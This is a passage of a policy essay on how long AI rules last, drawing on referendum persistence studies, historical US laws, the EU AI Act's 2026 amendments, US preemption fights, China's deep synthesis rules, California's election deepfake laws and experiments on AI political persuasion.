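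Freitas-Groff has since said he could see using 50 to 100 years in practice, rather than the 150 or so that his results seem to suggest. He was challenging the habit, among charities that fund political campaigns, of assuming that a victory brings a policy forward by about five years. The 40-year figure requires no extrapolation and is already eight times as long.

He also suggests that laws may last so long that technological change makes them irrelevant before legislators repeal them. For example, a statute on campaign deepfakes could still be in force in 2080 but have no effect because people no longer watch video.

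### Why the losers don't come back

Freitas-Groff argues that the results of these votes last because people stop paying attention. A policy usually gets onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, so interest will on average be lower afterwards, just as a student who gets her best mark ever will probably do a bit worse on the next test. Once the vote is over, the campaigners on both sides move on. A law that most voters have come to dislike can then survive because nobody organises a repeal. For the same reason, a defeated proposal can stay off the ballot even if most voters would now support it.

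He found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build up their own support over time. This fits poorly with the theory of policy feedback that Pierson and others defend. It doesn't refute the theory, since the typical referendum may be too small to create a constituency as a pension scheme does, but it suggests that a law can last for a century without a constituency.

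If Freitas-Groff is right, a law's survival is poor evidence that it is good or even popular. Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation by the university's social science institute, concludes that many policies are misaligned with social welfare. His account also implies that the people who decide what to propose have a great deal of power. He estimates that running a successful campaign raises the chance that a policy is in force later by around 60 percentage points, compared with about 40 for passing a measure that is already on the ballot. The difference arises because supporters of a measure that narrowly fails may try again, whereas an idea that nobody has taken up may be forgotten. The estimate of 60 depends on the strong assumption that a victory on the fifth attempt has the same lasting effect as one on the first.

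Fading attention doesn't explain every case. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Washington State’s Fiscal Suicide*, an attack on proposals for an income tax in Washington, quotes a report that the state's voters have rejected such taxes ten times since 1934. Campaigners there clearly didn't lose interest in the issue after losing a vote.

### Where persistence is weaker

The study counts a policy as in force if any version of it is in force, but for many laws the version matters a great deal. Freitas-Groff found signs that policies persist less when politicians can adjust the terms up or down. In Congress, for example, a failed bill often passes later in a weaker form, and he found something similar with taxes.

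Robinson and Tazhitdinova (2025) studied American state taxes back to 1910 and found that rates change often and vary widely between states, although the amount of variation has stayed much the same. A state could therefore keep an income tax for a hundred years while the amount its residents pay changes greatly from one decade to the next. Many AI rules have similarly adjustable terms, such as fines, size thresholds and deadlines for reporting an accident. We should expect these rules to last longer than their original terms.

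The study can also miss loose substitutes. Suppose voters reject a rule requiring audits of hiring software, and ten years later a court makes vendors liable for discrimination, so they all commission audits anyway. The original policy would count as absent, although most of what its supporters wanted has happened. Freitas-Groff thinks such cases are uncommon, because substitutes should be easier to find in some policy areas than others, and he sees hardly any difference between areas. But he has few observations on any single subject, so he could miss a special pattern in one area.

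He also found that policies persisted less when they directly affected more people or had more press coverage before the election season, as we would expect people to stay interested in those policies. He says the effect is not hugely dramatic. It matters for AI rules because AI is getting more attention every year.

### Towns that vote again

The best evidence of what renewed attempts can achieve comes from referendums on land conservation. American towns often need voters' permission to borrow or raise taxes to protect farms and open space. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 of these referendums, held by 1,031 municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Like Freitas-Groff, they compared towns where a measure narrowly passed with towns where one narrowly failed, and they checked that the two groups were similar in income,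 education and other characteristics.

Within five years of a narrow defeat, a town held on average 0.47 more referendums on land than a town with a narrow victory, and passed 0.28 more. Much of this happened within the first year, including about 0.3 of the extra referendums. Second attempts after a defeat succeeded about half the time. When the first vote failed by less than ten points, the margin improved by an average of 10.7 points at the next vote. Voters may have warmed to the idea, or the first result may have been low by chance for a town that usually favours conservation.

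Gill and colleagues infer that nearly half of the losing towns try again and that over a quarter of them eventually win. The estimates don't quite support this, because they are differences in the average number of referendums. A town that votes three times counts three times, and some of the difference may come from winning towns that had no need to vote again.

Still, defeat is clearly much less final here than a 40-point gap after a century might suggest. The two studies are compatible, though. If the 0.28 extra successes were all in different towns and all revived the original proposal, the gap would have fallen from 100 points to about 72 in five years. Freitas-Groff also found that many narrowly defeated proposals pass early on, but he followed them long enough to see that most of the others never do.

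The land study is limited too, because its records don't show whether a town's second vote was on the same land. If a developer builds on a meadow after a failed referendum, a successful one two years later can only protect other land. Gill and colleagues also report that the losing towns' conservation funding never caught up, on average, with that of the winning towns, even though a town can reverse its defeat within a couple of years.

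### Is AI like the typical referendum?

AI legislation in the 2020s looks more like the land votes than like an average state policy from 1912. Its organised supporters try again after a defeat, as the sponsor of the "No Robo Bosses Act" did within a year of the governor's veto. Rising attention can narrow the gap, because opponents may repeal rules that passed and supporters may revive rules that didn't. I therefore expect a gap of less than 40 points for prominent AI rules, though neither study shows how much less.

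But attention to AI doesn't necessarily extend to every AI rule. In 2040, legislators may discuss AI every week without anyone remembering that an old election statute dictates the exact words of a disclaimer. Minor provisions like this could last through neglect, as a rule about fishing licences could. Freitas-Groff's results probably apply better to these provisions than to the laws that make the news.

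### Four famous laws

Averages over hundreds of policies don't show how any particular law survives or dies. Four well-known American cases make this easier to see.

In October 1942, Congress let President Roosevelt freeze wages to control wartime inflation, but exempted reasonable insurance and pension benefits. Employers were short of workers and could not offer higher pay, so many offered health insurance instead. Tax officials decided in 1943 that workers owed no income tax on their employers' contributions to group policies, and Congress wrote this rule into the tax code in 1954. The share of Americans with private health insurance rose from about a tenth in 1940 to about half in 1950.

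The wage controls ended in 1946, but employers still insure more than 150 million people. Few health economists would design such a system from scratch, since people who lose their jobs can lose their insurance too. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on the most expensive employer plans, but it postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. Tens of millions of families would notice any change to their insurance at once, which creates the kind of policy feedback that Freitas-Groff did not find in the referendums he studied.

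Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It attracted little public notice at the time. The main dispute was over the same Act's ban on indecent material online, most of which the Supreme Court struck down in 1997. Later that year a federal appeals court read Section 230 very broadly, and companies built social networks, review sites and marketplaces assuming they would not be liable for their users' words.

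By 2020 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden had called for the repeal of Section 230, but Congress has made only one major exception to it, for sex trafficking, in 2018. The theory of fading interest doesn't explain how the law survived such an enormous increase in attention. Part of the reason is that its critics disagree, with many Democrats wanting platforms to remove more of what users post and many Republicans wanting them to remove less.

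Prohibition had much stronger legal protection than either of these. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Because the ban was part of the Constitution, repeal needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the amendment, said there was as much chance of repeal as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states completed the repeal in December 1933, less than 14 years after the ban began.

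Millions of people resented Prohibition, and many ignored it. The Depression then made a legal, taxable drinks industry very attractive to governments short of money. Some of Prohibition's effects long outlasted it, because repeal left states free to make their own rules on alcohol, and Mississippi stayed dry until 1966.

Federal regulation of US airline routes and fares lasted forty years before Congress reversed it. From 1938, a federal agency, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between which states and what they could charge. Most of the large airlines wanted to keep this system. However, the Board had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged much less for similar distances. Senate hearings in 1975 publicised the difference. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and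 the Board closed at the end of 1984.

Airline deregulation has now lasted longer than the system of fixed fares it replaced. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, new competitors appeared, and no agency remained whose staff could propose a return to fixed fares.

### What made the difference?

Legal entrenchment did not determine how long these rules lasted, because the only one in the Constitution lasted the shortest time. Age was not decisive either, since the airline rules were forty years old when Congress abolished them.

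A more promising answer, from *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation and the Unrecognized Welfare State* (2001), is that a policy keeps more support over time if it defines its beneficiaries broadly. This fits health insurance well, but it fits the airline rules less well, because they mainly protected a handful of companies and still lasted four decades. Perhaps narrow support is enough until somebody draws attention to the cost.

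The opponents of the two rules that were repealed could also agree on an alternative. In 1933 people remembered legal beer, and in 1978 they could look at airfares within California. Critics of Section 230 don't agree on a replacement. Neither do critics of employer health insurance, some of whom want the government to insure everyone while others want people to buy their own. On this account, an AI rule would be most vulnerable to repeal if many people felt burdened by it and could see a simple replacement working in a neighboring state.

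We shouldn't put much weight on this, because famous cases are a biased sample. People remember laws that had surprising consequences or collapsed dramatically, and forget the hundreds that quietly stayed in force or lapsed. With only four cases, it is also easy to find some feature that separates the survivors from the rest. Freitas-Groff avoided the bias toward famous cases by including every close referendum in the states he covered.

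The cases also lack his comparison with what would have happened without each law. Hospital insurance plans were already growing in the 1930s, so employers might have provided health insurance even without the wage freeze. European governments deregulated their airlines in stages between 1987 and 1997. If the United States would have done the same by 1990 without the 1978 Act, the Act added only about twelve years of deregulation, however long it stays in force.

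## Have AI rules made so far stayed in place?

General AI laws are too new for a study like Freitas-Groff's, since hardly any existed before 2022. But governments have already amended, revoked or tried to override several of them, which is a first, weak test of the claim that early rules are hard to change.

### The AI Act after two years

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the next three years. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires providers of chatbots to ensure that users are told they are talking to a machine. Most of its detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and border control, or keep products like lifts and medical devices safe. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check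 training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Leicht's *A Moving Target*, the drafters began by regulating finished systems and added the chapter at the last minute, when general-purpose models became important. Soon afterwards, developers began to get better results by having models compute for longer when answering, which made training compute a worse guide to what a model can do.

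Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, published before the EU amended its AI Act, predicted that the Act would be "difficult to amend" and warned that it might lock institutions into a trajectory that doesn't match how AI develops. The first prediction now looks wrong. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU took about eight months to change the Act, after spending over three years passing it.

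A deadline helped the amendments pass. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendments took effect. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators missed their late-April target because they disagreed about the list of regulated products, and that the August date put them under pressure to finish.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the duties for sensitive uses to 2 December 2027 and the duties for products to 2 August 2028. It explains that the technical standards firms need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those firms. The table lists the other main changes and what stayed the same.

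| Part of the AI Act | Kept | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | All the original bans | New bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk systems | The category and its core requirements | Later start dates; a clearer and narrower test for "safety components"; machinery moved to its own law |
| General-purpose models | Developers' duties and the 10²⁵ threshold | The procedure for approving codes of practice |
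| Definitions | "AI system", "provider", "deployer" and nearly all the rest | A new definition of "safety component"; two new definitions of company size |
| Institutions | The AI Office, the AI Board and national authorities | More powers for the AI Office |
| Staff training | A duty to promote AI literacy | No duty to ensure a sufficient level of it |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes on the text of the Act, shows that the opening articles changed little. The list of people and companies the Act applies to is unchanged.

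The changes also depended on whether a duty was already in force. The high-risk duties that the EU postponed had not yet taken effect. Among the main duties already in force, the EU added to the bans, left the obligations on developers of general-purpose models unchanged and relaxed the duty to train staff. The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that a legislature can delay a rule before firms have finished preparing for it. It is much weaker evidence about rules that firms have followed for ten years, which are the rules that arguments about switching costs concern.

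The survival of the 10²⁵ threshold is harder to interpret. It stayed even though critics like Leicht had explained what was wrong with it a year earlier and a number is easy to change. But the Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without new legislation, so negotiators may simply have seen no need to discuss it in the Omnibus.

### A delay with lasting effects

Postponing a duty by sixteen months could have much longer effects because of how the Act treats older products. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant cut-off date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

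If a company launches a program in November 2027 that ranks job applicants, it could still be selling the program to new employers in 2032 without the documentation and risk management that a competitor launching in January 2028 would need. Under the original date, the first company would have had to comply from the start.

The importance of this exemption depends on how often providers redesign their systems. Most AI software changes so quickly that the exemption may not last long, whereas a lift controller might stay the same for fifteen years. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve a design, which could keep some old systems in use longer.

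The Act could also lose much of its content while its categories stay in place. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product laws already protect people equally well, and limit the Act's requirements there. The EU has gone further for machinery, which is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. People will have the same protection under another law if the Commission does this well, but otherwise the high-risk category will remain in the Act while covering fewer of the machines that can hurt people.

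### An order that lasted fifteen months

The first major US federal rule on advanced AI lasted less than 15 months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other provisions, it required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

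This is roughly what we should expect of an executive order, since one person can issue it without persuading a legislature and a successor can cancel it just as easily. We can therefore infer little from the order about how long statutes last, though the quickest way to make a rule may also be the least durable.

Some effects of Biden's executive order on AI outlasted it. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute after Biden signed the order, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission but did not close it. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in California's SB 53, a failed Utah bill and the main frontier AI bill in Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The drafters probably took this number from the order or from each other, though they may have had independent reasons to choose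 it. If they copied it, a rule that was in force for less than fifteen months still helps determine which companies later laws cover.

### The fight over preemption

Most American AI rules come from the states. Attempts to stop them rely on preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. In 2025 a budget bill before Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Writing just after the vote, Leicht thought the contest had been much closer than the final count.

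The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation impliedly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

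A threat may work even if the courts would eventually reject it. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill.

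Congress has also considered narrower versions of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June, which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed in a joint letter. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would set federal rules for developers of the largest models and bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce laws that apply to everybody and regulate those who use AI.

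The November 2026 elections changed what kind of preemption is likely. Democrats won both houses, and Trahan began rewriting the bill to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lawyers call this a floor, as opposed to a ceiling that states may not exceed. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. A floor would also raise the question of who decides which law is weaker when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports but no audits.

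The election made a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely, but Democrats can't replace those laws with a strong federal one without help from some Republicans. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

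### How preemption can make the absence of a rule last

A moratorium without federal standards would leave many AI developers with no AI-specific rules, and it could last as long as any other statute. Repealing it would take a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. The companies it frees from regulation would have good reason to defend it, and everyone else might stop paying attention.

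Preemption also reduces the number of places where a rule can start. Suppose ten states are interested in a rule against some harm, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing it in any given year. There is an 89% chance that at least one passes it within a year. Suppose instead that Congress has barred states from acting and has a 5% chance of passing the rule each year. There is then a 60% chance that the country still has no such rule after ten years.

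Without state laws, people also can't see how an alternative works. Cheap flights within California and Texas once showed people an alternative to federal control of airfares, and discredited that control. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" for this reason in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

A freeze on state AI laws could have lasting effects even if it has a time limit. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, to avoid burdening a young industry. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. This is only one case, and a ban on taxes is unusually popular, but it shows that a temporary freeze can become permanent. Fiefia, who opposes a three-year freeze on AI laws, says that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Even if the freeze ended on time, companies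 would by then have designed products and signed contracts on the assumption that no state rules applied.

The trade association CCIA, which argues for a single standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, says state rules sometimes conflict, as when states require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. He says the costs fall most heavily on small businesses. These costs are real, but CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 depends on its own assumptions about how much faster AI would spread.

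Congress need not leave the subject unregulated, however. Butler suggests that federal law match the strongest state protections, which would also give companies a common standard. A preemption clause prolongs the absence of a rule only to the extent that Congress removes more protection than it provides. Section 230 did this for websites by overriding inconsistent state laws while requiring very little of platforms.

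### What China kept

China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video, on 25 November 2022. The rules required providers to label synthetic content that might mislead people. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. By 15 August 2023, China had a second set of rules in force, the Interim Measures for generative AI services.

Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, describes the first deep synthesis rules as a striking example of regulation quickly becoming obsolete. He argues that the public had never heard of deep synthesis, and that basic provisions written for a niche technology couldn't deal with the effects of widespread use. By his account, the rules lasted less than nine months before the government had to start again.

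China didn't repeal its 2022 deep synthesis provisions when it issued later AI rules. Article 12 of the Interim Measures for generative AI requires providers to label generated images and video in accordance with those provisions. The more detailed labelling measures issued in 2025 also refer to the 2022 provisions to define which services must add a visible label. The later rules also kept service providers responsible for what their systems produce.

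Lawyers still have to look up what "deep synthesis" means because newer rules refer to it, even though the term has gone out of fashion, as Neuillé says. Early rules commonly persist this way. Officials in a hurry find it quicker to cite an existing provision than to rewrite it, and once several later rules cite it, removing it means amending all of them.

### Does copying make a law harder to change?

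Other governments have borrowed from the AI Act, or at least from the same ideas. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that bans AI systems that pose excessive risk and regulates high-risk ones. Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" systems and divided duties between developers and deployers.

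American states soon turned away from this model. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, Texas removed most of the high-risk duties from its own bill before passing it that June, and Colorado replaced its Act in May 2026 with a law mainly about giving people notice. The EU postponed its high-risk duties two months later. The spread of the EU's model didn't stop the EU from revising its law or Colorado from abandoning its own.

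Countries that copy a law don't usually need to keep matching it. If the EU changes the start date of its AI law, South Korea's law still works. But if governments began to accept each other's safety certificates, a country that changed its requirements might lose access to a market. Large companies can create a weaker link between countries' laws if they build one compliance programme for several countries and lobby to keep the laws similar.

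Definitions seem to last longer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The definition in the EU's AI Act closely resembles it, describing a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its surroundings. Colorado and California used very similar wording in their statutes, and the EU did not change its definition in 2026.

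A shared definition is useful to companies that operate in many places, so a legislature needs a good reason to depart from it. It is also broad enough that few people have a reason to oppose it. Copying may therefore do less to protect a particular law than to preserve its ideas in other laws after the original is gone, as happened with Biden's threshold.

### How much can we learn from two years?

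By Freitas-Groff's generous measure of survival, the AI Act and China's 2022 rules are still in force, but Biden's order is not. By a stricter measure that required the original terms and dates to still apply, the AI Act would fail too. The Omnibus can therefore be cited as evidence both that AI rules are constantly revised and that they persist.

The record is evidence against the strong claim that governments can't change early AI rules. The EU amended its main AI law before most of it applied, and China added to its rules within a year. This should somewhat reassure people who fear that one bad clause written in 2024 will bind everyone for decades, and people who oppose new rules because they think mistakes would be permanent.

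It counts for much less against the claim that the categories and institutions will last. Suppose one person thinks the AI Act's basic categories have a 98% chance of surviving each year, and another thinks 90%. The first would give them a 96% chance of surviving two years, and the second 81%. They did survive, but this is only about 1.2 times as likely on the first view as on the second. Over twenty years the chances would be 67% and 12%, so we could learn a great deal from the result.

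AI laws may not keep changing as quickly as they have so far. If they follow the pattern of the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, we should expect many revisions now and far fewer later, when legislators have moved on to other issues. So even if many rules are revised early, those that remain could still last a long time.

We also can't tell how hard it would be to abolish the AI Act's categories, because the negotiators didn't try. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a simplification, and the final text describes its changes as targeted. The categories may have survived because too many people now depend on them, or because most governments still think they are sensible.

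A better test will begin on 2 December 2027, when the duties for sensitive uses are due to start. The EU may postpone them again, and they might then never take effect, as happened with the American tax on expensive health plans. If they start, firms will hire staff, buy audits and redesign their products to comply. The next attempt to amend the Act will then show whether those investments make the rules harder to change.

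## What is at stake in rules on AI in elections?

Election rules are part of how people revise all rules, including the election rules themselves, so mistakes in them could be unusually hard to correct. If California passes a bad rule about dismissing workers, voters can elect a legislature that repeals it, but they would have to repeal a bad election rule through the elections it governs.

Election rules can make their own repeal harder, as they did in the American South. In 1898 Louisiana adopted a constitution with literacy and property tests designed to stop black citizens from voting. The state had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The people with the most reason to vote against the tests could no longer vote, and literacy tests survived there until Congress, rather than Louisiana's own elections, ended them through the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

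### From a campaign rule to a lasting effect

The argument that early rules on AI in elections could have similarly long effects goes like this:

1. The rules change what voters see and hear, or who can afford to reach them.
2. This changes enough votes in the same direction to decide some elections.
3. The winners pass laws and appoint judges that the losers would not have.
4. The winners also keep the rules that helped them, and so become more likely to win again.

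The third step is hardly in doubt. The fourth is plausible, but much depends on how much the rules help. Suppose the party that benefits from a rule always keeps it, and the other party repeals it as soon as it wins. If each party has a 50% chance at every election, the rule survives one more election on average. If the rule raises its party's chance to 52%, it survives 1.08 elections. If it raises the chance to 90%, it survives nine, which is 36 years when elections come every four years. A small advantage does almost nothing to protect a rule. The rule may still last because the other party forgets about it, as happened with many of the policies in the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, but that could happen to any rule.

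The second step is the weakest, because Louisiana's tests removed voters, whereas most of the AI rules passed so far restrict what campaigns may show voters. Campaigns on both sides can also adapt to such a rule, so it would have a lasting effect on who governs only if it mattered a lot and kept favouring the same side.

### Two California laws and a parody

On 17 September 2024 Governor Newsom signed two laws against deceptive election content. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 forbade people to knowingly and with malice distribute certain materially deceptive content in the 120 days before a California election, and sometimes for 60 days afterwards. AB 2655 required online platforms with at least a million users in the state to remove some deceptive content about candidates, label other content as manipulated within 72 hours of a report, and give users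 a way to report both.

Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued on the same day. That July he had posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Newsom said such videos should be illegal.

Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 after 15 days and made the order permanent in August 2025. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that restrict political speech because of its content, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez thought fact-checking and replies from other speakers would restrict speech less. He called the law "well intentioned but constitutionally infirm", according to MLex's *California law prohibiting deceptive election communications enjoined by US judge* (2025). According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls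 v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers, he also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

AB 2655, California's law on deepfakes, failed for a different reason. Mendez ruled in 2025 that removing and labelling users' posts is what publishers do, and that Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, therefore overrides the state law. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal group that opposes the law, points out in an appeal brief that California's legislators had expected this conflict. They included a promise to leave Section 230 alone in their first draft but deleted it five weeks later, and a Senate committee then predicted the lawsuit.

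California appealed in September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the state asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655, and that X and other challengers asked the court in March 2026 to keep the law blocked.

### Older laws and European ones

Other regulators have relied on laws that were not written for AI. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so campaigns generally need people's consent before using such voices to call their mobile phones. The ruling was quick because Congress did not have to vote,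 but it may not last. A later Commission could reverse it, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges need not accept the Commission's reading of that law.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or people's voting behaviour as high-risk. The duties for these systems are now due to start in December 2027. The category excludes tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for planning canvassing routes. Because it depends on a system's intended purpose, an ordinary chatbot is not covered, but a campaign that turned one into a canvasser could take on the legal duties of a provider.

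A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label identifying the sponsor, and advertisers to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online. It also bans sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU.

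### Why a ruling can outlast a statute

Congress could revive AB 2655 by passing an ordinary statute that amends Section 230. But if higher courts agree with Mendez about AB 2839, neither Congress nor California's legislature can bring that law back. Its supporters would have to wait for judges to change their minds or get the Constitution amended. Amendments have overturned Supreme Court decisions only a handful of times, most recently in 1971, when one gave 18-year-olds the right to vote in state elections.

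A court ruling on an election law can last much longer than the law itself, as happened in campaign finance. Congress limited campaign spending in 1974, and the Supreme Court struck the limits down in 1976, in *Buckley v. Valeo*. That ruling has lasted fifty years, and California's Senate Judiciary Committee cited it in 2024 when it examined AB 2655.

A ruling of this kind makes the absence of a rule harder to change. Legislators can try again with something narrower, such as a short disclaimer on paid advertisements, but each new attempt has to satisfy the courts as well as the voters.

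Mendez's decision does not have this force yet, because he is a trial judge and other judges are free to disagree with him. A decision by the Ninth Circuit would bind the federal courts in nine states. But even a ruling that doesn't bind other judges can influence legislators. The Vermont legislature's papers on S.23, a bill about synthetic media in elections, include a copy of Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Legislators who expect to lose in court may weaken a bill or drop it, and then no judge considers whether the original would have been upheld.

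The appeal could also leave California worse off. Because Mendez decided the AB 2655 case under Section 230, he never had to rule on whether that law violates the First Amendment. If the Ninth Circuit reverses him on Section 230, courts will have to answer the constitutional question, and California could then lose on grounds that Congress cannot change.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Large experiments now show that conversations with AI can shift political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most effective strategy, giving people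 a lot of information, moved them by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Two of the results matter for how rules are written. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point on average, so the EU's restrictions on targeting would do very little to reduce persuasion. Extra training for persuasion made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one from 2024, so a rule that applied only to the biggest developers would miss many systems that campaigns could use.

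Opinions about candidates are harder to shift than opinions about issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Harris or Trump in 2024. Three rounds of messages moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support, and about a third of the shift remained after a month. The effect was larger among people who opposed the model's candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. The effect exceeded 10 points in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

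The evidence that conversation makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The Hackenburg study is very large, which is a reason to give it more weight on this point. Both studies found that customisation adds little.

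AI may also be more persuasive than the people campaigns already employ. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising with the same AI, it still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

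The advantage vanished when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a human debater, with roughly 51 words per message and a 92-second wait. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. People were also very bad at noticing which claims were false. If the AI persuades through volume, limiting message length might do more than requiring a disclaimer, especially since the researchers cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. American courts would probably be even more hostile to such a limit than to a disclaimer requirement.

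In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the same researchers contacted the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in the spring would therefore do little for a candidate in November, though nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### From a changed mind to a changed result

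Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, and in the 2026 study they talked for a median of 14 minutes. A campaign has to find people who will do this without pay, while its opponents are also sending messages. A three-point shift on a scale of support may also change no votes, since everyone could become slightly warmer towards a candidate they still do not intend to vote for.

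Suppose, generously, that a campaign gets 5% of voters into such a conversation just before the election, and 3% of those switch to its candidate. Then 0.15% of voters switch, which moves the margin by 0.3 points. The closest state in the 2024 presidential election was Wisconsin, with a margin of about 0.9 points. An effect of this size would decide very few races, and the opposing campaign could cancel it by doing the same.

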